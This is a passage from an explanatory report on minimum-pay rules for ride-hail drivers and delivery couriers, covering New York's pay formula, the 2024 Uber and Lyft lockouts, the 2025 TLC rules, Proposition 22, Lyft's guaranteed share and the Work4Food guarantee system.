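Fares rose 5.9% over the same year. The companies absorbed part of the higher pay by taking a smaller commission, and passengers may have covered some of the rest. But fares in Chicago, which had no pay rule, followed a similar path. Trips continued to grow, rising 5.9% in the last three quarters of 2019, compared with 3.6% in Chicago and 8.3% in Seattle.

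Pay per trip rose most when the city was quietest, between 10 am and 4 pm on weekdays. It rose 15.4% in those hours because more of the trips had paid less than the new minimum. Koustas and colleagues broke the results down by hour but not by borough, so their results don't show whether drivers in outlying districts gained as much.

Other changes came around the same time as the pay rule. The city had capped the number of app vehicles in August 2018, and a state charge of $2.75 on app trips in central and lower Manhattan began the day after the pay rule. In April 2019 Uber and Lyft stopped signing up new drivers. That freeze is probably why the gain lasted, unlike the gains from Uber's earlier fare increases. Hall interprets the New York result the same way and concludes that a company can raise hourly earnings only by limiting driver entry.

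The median full-time app driver now makes about $61 an hour before expenses, up from $46 in 2019, according to the *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026). These hourly figures probably leave out waiting time, because Koustas and colleagues found that drivers averaged only $30.75 per hour online in 2019.

### The lockouts of 2024

The formula gave Uber and Lyft a reason to keep drivers busy, and in 2024 they found a cheap way to appear to do so. Until August 2025, TLC recalculated industry-wide utilisation every January. The formula used 58% if utilisation over the previous year had been at least 53%. Otherwise it used the lower actual figure, which raised the minimum pay for every trip.

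A drop from 53% to 52% would therefore have cut the divisor from 58% to 52% and raised minimum pay by 11.5%, or about $3.30 on the 7.5-mile trip at early 2025 rates.

If drivers are online for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 520 of them, utilisation is 52%. If the companies lock idle drivers out of the app for 20 of those hours, utilisation rises to 520 ÷ 980, or 53.1%, without changing any passenger's ride. Actual utilisation over the twelve months to April 2024 was 53.3%, barely above the threshold, and Uber began its lockouts in May.

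The lockouts removed paid work as well as idle time. Some drivers reported that their wages had fallen by as much as 50%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). Bloomberg's reporters then asked drivers to send screenshots through WhatsApp. Nearly 900 drivers sent more than 7,300 in three weeks from mid-August, according to a team member's account, *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies' Labor Lockouts* (Global Investigative Journalism Network).

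- Lockouts happened at practically every hour of every day.
- On 109 occasions, Uber locked out drivers during time slots it had guaranteed them.
- More than 430 lockouts took place near a surge zone, and in almost half of these the surge then increased.

The drivers who replied were about 1% of those registered in the city, and those with the most lockouts had the most reason to reply, so the screenshots can't show how many hours a typical driver lost. But lockouts near surge zones are hard to reconcile with Uber's explanation that it restricted access "at times of low demand".

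Uber called lockouts "horrible" and said its only alternative was to remove drivers altogether. Lyft gave a similar answer. The New York City Comptroller (2024) claimed that lockouts were cheating drivers out of hundreds of millions of dollars. That amount is plausible as an estimate of what a higher minimum would have cost. An 11.5% rise on 239 million trips a year, at the 2019 average of $16.20 a trip, is about $450 million, but only if every trip paid the minimum.

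Hourly pay figures don't show this kind of loss. A driver who planned to work ten hours but could log in for only six may still have a good hourly rate for the day. Lockouts under a rule meant to protect her income made it lower and less predictable.

Uber stopped its lockouts in early September 2024, and Lyft did so some months later. A deal the city brokered that summer had not settled the matter. According to amNewYork, the drivers' union called the deal "phony" because, in the union's view, Uber had agreed to end lockouts only if Lyft increased its own.

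### The 2025 rules

TLC's response took effect on 1 August 2025:

- The utilisation rates are now fixed at 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance. TLC can change them only through a formal rule change with public comment.
- A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before it restricts her access on a given day.
- Once a driver has logged in, the company must let her keep working for 16 hours. The period restarts after eight consecutive hours offline.
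- Companies must report why a vehicle became unavailable, with "supply management" as one of the listed reasons.

Each breach of the notice or access rules carries a $500 fine. Companies can still lock drivers out if they announce it three days ahead. They can also cut off a driver without notice for refusing too many trips, which makes it riskier to turn down a ride to the edge of the city.

The fixed rates remove the companies' incentive to lock drivers out, but also their incentive to keep drivers busy. If Uber and Lyft signed up many more drivers and utilisation fell to 45%, the minimum for each trip would not change, and the average driver would earn 84% of the intended pay for her time until TLC changed the rule. The main protection against this is now the cap on vehicle licences. The city had 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles in early 2026, 14% fewer than in August 2019, according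 to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026).

Rewarding high utilisation can worsen traffic in city centres. Hall's review describes a model by Zhang and Nie in which a city requires platforms to keep their fleets busy. The platforms comply by cutting fares in the crowded centre, where passengers are easiest to find, and traffic there gets worse.

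The new rates also shifted pay from faster trips to slower ones. The per-mile minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 and the per-minute minimum rose from $0.605 to $0.659, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*. TLC described the change as a 5% increase on a typical trip, but that was relative to 2024 rates. The increase over the previous month's rates was about 1% for the same trip.

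| Trip of 30 minutes | July 2025 | August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 miles (15 miles an hour) | $28.76 | $29.08 | +1.1% |
| 15 miles (30 miles an hour) | $39.36 | $38.39 | −2.5% |

Minimum pay fell for trips faster than about 19 miles an hour, which are more common towards the edge of the city than in Manhattan traffic. The old formula divided miles by the 58% figure used for time, which overstated how far drivers travel empty on average, so the correction is reasonable for the city as a whole. But drivers who often return empty from distant drop-offs cover more unpaid miles than average, and they lost money from the change.

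### Proposition 22

California's Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, keeps drivers as independent contractors and guarantees them 120% of the minimum wage for engaged time, plus a payment for mileage.

The 20% premium makes up for unpaid waiting only if the wait is short. Leaving mileage aside, the guarantee reaches the minimum wage for every hour online only if a driver is engaged for at least 83% of that time (100 ÷ 120). The average Toronto driver was engaged for about 65% of the time in early 2024. At that share, a Californian driver would be guaranteed 78% of the minimum wage per hour online, and a driver in a quiet suburb who was engaged half the time would be guaranteed 60%.

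The engaged-time rule handles long pickups better than New York's rule does. Under Proposition 22, a 15-minute drive to reach a passenger adds 15 minutes to the guaranteed time. New York's minimum for a ten-minute ride is the same whether the driver was two minutes away or fifteen. California's rule would therefore follow the work of a driver who gets a steady run of distant requests more closely, but a driver who gets few requests of any kind does worse under it.

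Platforms have no reason to lock drivers out under an engaged-time rule. But the rule does little to raise hourly earnings over time, because it doesn't pay for the longer waits that result when higher pay attracts more drivers. Hall therefore argues that a minimum works only if it covers all logged-in time.

### Lyft's guaranteed share

Lyft guarantees drivers at least 70% of what their passengers pay each week after fees, regardless of how many hours they work. If a driver's passengers pay $400 after fees, she gets at least $280, which is $14 an hour if she was online for 20 hours and $7 if she was online for 40. Because the guarantee applies to the weekly total, Lyft can keep half of one fare as long as it keeps less of the others.

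Li and colleagues measured the guarantee's effects by comparing drivers in Los Angeles, one of the first markets to get it, with drivers in neighbouring Orange County and San Bernardino, which got it three months later. They used data on about 47 million rides over 25 weeks and checked the results against drivers near the border between the markets, the same weeks a year earlier, and the first week alone.

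Drivers covered by the guarantee worked more hours for Lyft, drove in longer sessions, completed more trips an hour, and earned more per hour and per trip. Passengers opened the app more often, and a larger share of their requests ended in a ride. Li and colleagues found no loss to Lyft's earnings and call the result a "win-win-win". They suggest that platform guarantees could replace government minimum wages.

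This goes beyond the evidence. Drivers can cross from Orange County into Los Angeles, so some of the extra hours may have come from the comparison markets, which would inflate the measured effect. The border test is meant to address this. In preliminary results, drivers who also worked for other apps responded more strongly, which suggests that Lyft gained hours from Uber. If Uber had matched the guarantee, part of the gain would have disappeared. The comparison also lasted only three months after the launch, not much longer than the roughly eight weeks Uber drivers' hourly earnings took to fall back after fare increases.

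Demand grew mainly in a few very busy areas, and Li and colleagues warn that this could increase inequality between places. Drivers who receive a share of fares benefit most in areas with the most fares. Li and colleagues also found some signs that drivers strategically used the new information about how each trip's fare was split.

Under a percentage guarantee, Lyft can still earn more by raising fares, since 30% of a higher fare is more money. According to Hall, some economists have proposed capping the platform's cut at a fixed dollar amount per trip instead. Under such a cap, a platform can increase its profit only by serving more trips.

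### A wage for every logged-in hour

The third kind of floor, a minimum for each worker's own online time, is the subject of a system for food delivery called Work4Food, which Nair, Yadav and colleagues (2022) present in *Gigs with Guarantees*. The platform promises every courier a certain amount of work for each hour she is logged in. If the orders don't provide it, the platform pays for the missing work anyway:

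top-up = p × max(0, g × hours logged in − hours worked)

Here p is the pay for an hour of work and g is the share of logged-in time that the platform guarantees as work. To meet a minimum wage, p × g has to equal that wage.

Suppose ten couriers log in for eight hours each and there are 32 hours of work to share, so they work 40% of the time. The minimum wage is 60 units an hour.

| Guarantee (g) | Pay per hour worked (p) | Pay for work | Top-ups | Total cost |
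|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 |
| 40% | 150 | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |
| 80% | 75 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 |

Nair and colleagues prove that the platform's cost is lowest when the guarantee equals the share of time that couriers work. A lower guarantee forces the platform to pay a higher rate for every hour of work. A higher one costs the same in total, but some couriers then do most of the work while others collect top-ups. The proof assumes that the software can share the work evenly. In practice it can't do so perfectly, so some top-ups remain.

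At the cheapest setting, the platform's total pay is the minimum wage multiplied by the hours that couriers are logged in. If twenty couriers log in instead of ten, the platform pays 9,600 to deliver the same orders. Each extra courier costs 480 a day and brings in no extra revenue. No platform can guarantee this pay to everyone who wants to join, so such a guarantee always comes with a limit on entry.

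Work4Food applies the limit when a courier logs in. She states how long she plans to stay, and a statistical model predicts how much work there will be for her. If the prediction is below the guarantee, the platform can either turn her away or accept her with a personal guarantee set at the predicted level. For each batch of orders, the software favours couriers who are still below their guarantee, because giving them work costs the platform nothing extra, while also trying to keep delivery times short.

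The researchers replayed real orders from three Indian cities. The results here are for one of those cities, with the same guarantee for all couriers. FoodMatch optimizes only for delivery speed, while FairFoody, described earlier, evens out couriers' hourly income.

| | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time | 15.9 minutes | 16.1 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| Gini coefficient of income per logged-in hour | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
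| Average work per courier | 2.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Platform's cost (million units) | 1.75 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

Work4Food removed most of the pay inequality among couriers and cost the platform about 6% more than FoodMatch. About a ninth of Work4Food's total cost was top-ups to couriers' pay. FairFoody made pay equally even, but it sent couriers on longer rides to restaurants, and the platform paid for the extra work.

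The guarantee helps couriers in quiet districts less than these figures suggest. The prediction depends partly on location, so couriers who log in where orders are scarce are the most likely to be turned away or given a low personal guarantee. Giving every courier the same guarantee, with no refusals, would protect them, but the platform would then pay for every courier who chose to wait in a quiet place.

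Real platforms also respond to floors by limiting entry. New York City has a minimum for food couriers, which it proposed to base on all working time, not just the time from pickup to drop-off, as the Economic Policy Institute noted. In some markets, couriers can now go online only when there is enough demand or if they have reserved a shift, according to Hall. The Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings* contrasts New York with Seattle, where companies kept adding couriers after a delivery floor began in January 2024. According to Lebowitz's *'Really Precarious'* (2026), a New York City report found in October 2026 that the floor had raised couriers' wages but that the job was still unstable because the apps removed workers.

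Limits on entry have drawbacks for drivers too. An estimate in Hall's review found that the median Uber driver gains more than twice as much from flexible work as from a job with fixed hours. Someone who drives for two hours after another job may accept a lower wage in return for being able to log in at any time.

### Public schemes for underserved areas

Cities have tried using licences to get taxis to serve outlying districts. New York created green taxis in 2013 because yellow taxis seldom went outside central Manhattan. Green taxis may pick up passengers who hail them on the street in the other boroughs and northern Manhattan, but not in the centre. The licence does not give drivers any extra pay for working in these areas.

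TLC issued only 35 new green-taxi licences in the year to January 2026. It requires pay records only from Uber and Lyft, so there are no comparable figures for what green-taxi drivers earn.

Uber and Lyft have grown in the areas green taxis were meant to serve. In the year to January 2026, their trips rose by between 7.5% and 9.4% in each of the four outer boroughs and fell 6.1% in Manhattan. TLC thinks one cause is that Uber passes requests to yellow taxis, which leaves its own drivers freer to stay outside Manhattan. Yellow taxis took more than 800,000 of these requests in Manhattan in a single month. The average passenger wait was between 4.4 and 6.6 minutes in every borough, but some neighbourhoods may have much longer waits.

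Other public money goes to passengers. Innisfil, Ontario, replaced its local buses with subsidised Uber trips that cost riders a few dollars. Monrovia, California, pays up to $15 towards a Lyft ride after the passenger pays the first $6. Such schemes make most sense where buses run nearly empty. The median Uber or Lyft fare in 2024 was $15.99. Hall calculates that 68% of American transit services cost more than that per passenger, but these services carry only 8% of transit trips.

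A fare subsidy can help drivers by giving them more trips. If four drivers serve a suburb and a subsidy raises requests from three an hour to six, each driver's time between trips falls from about 80 minutes to 40. More drivers may then arrive until drivers' waits lengthen again. In that case the benefit goes mainly to residents, who get a car sooner. Hall's review reports no measurements of what drivers earn under these schemes.

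New York pays drivers directly to serve one underserved group, passengers who use wheelchairs. Taxi owners can get $20,000 towards an accessible vehicle and up to $10,000 more towards running it, and drivers earn a $10 bonus for trips booked through the accessible call centres. More than 58% of the city's active taxis are now accessible, according to Hines. A city could pay a similar bonus for pickups in districts with long waits, and TLC already has the trip records it would need to choose them.
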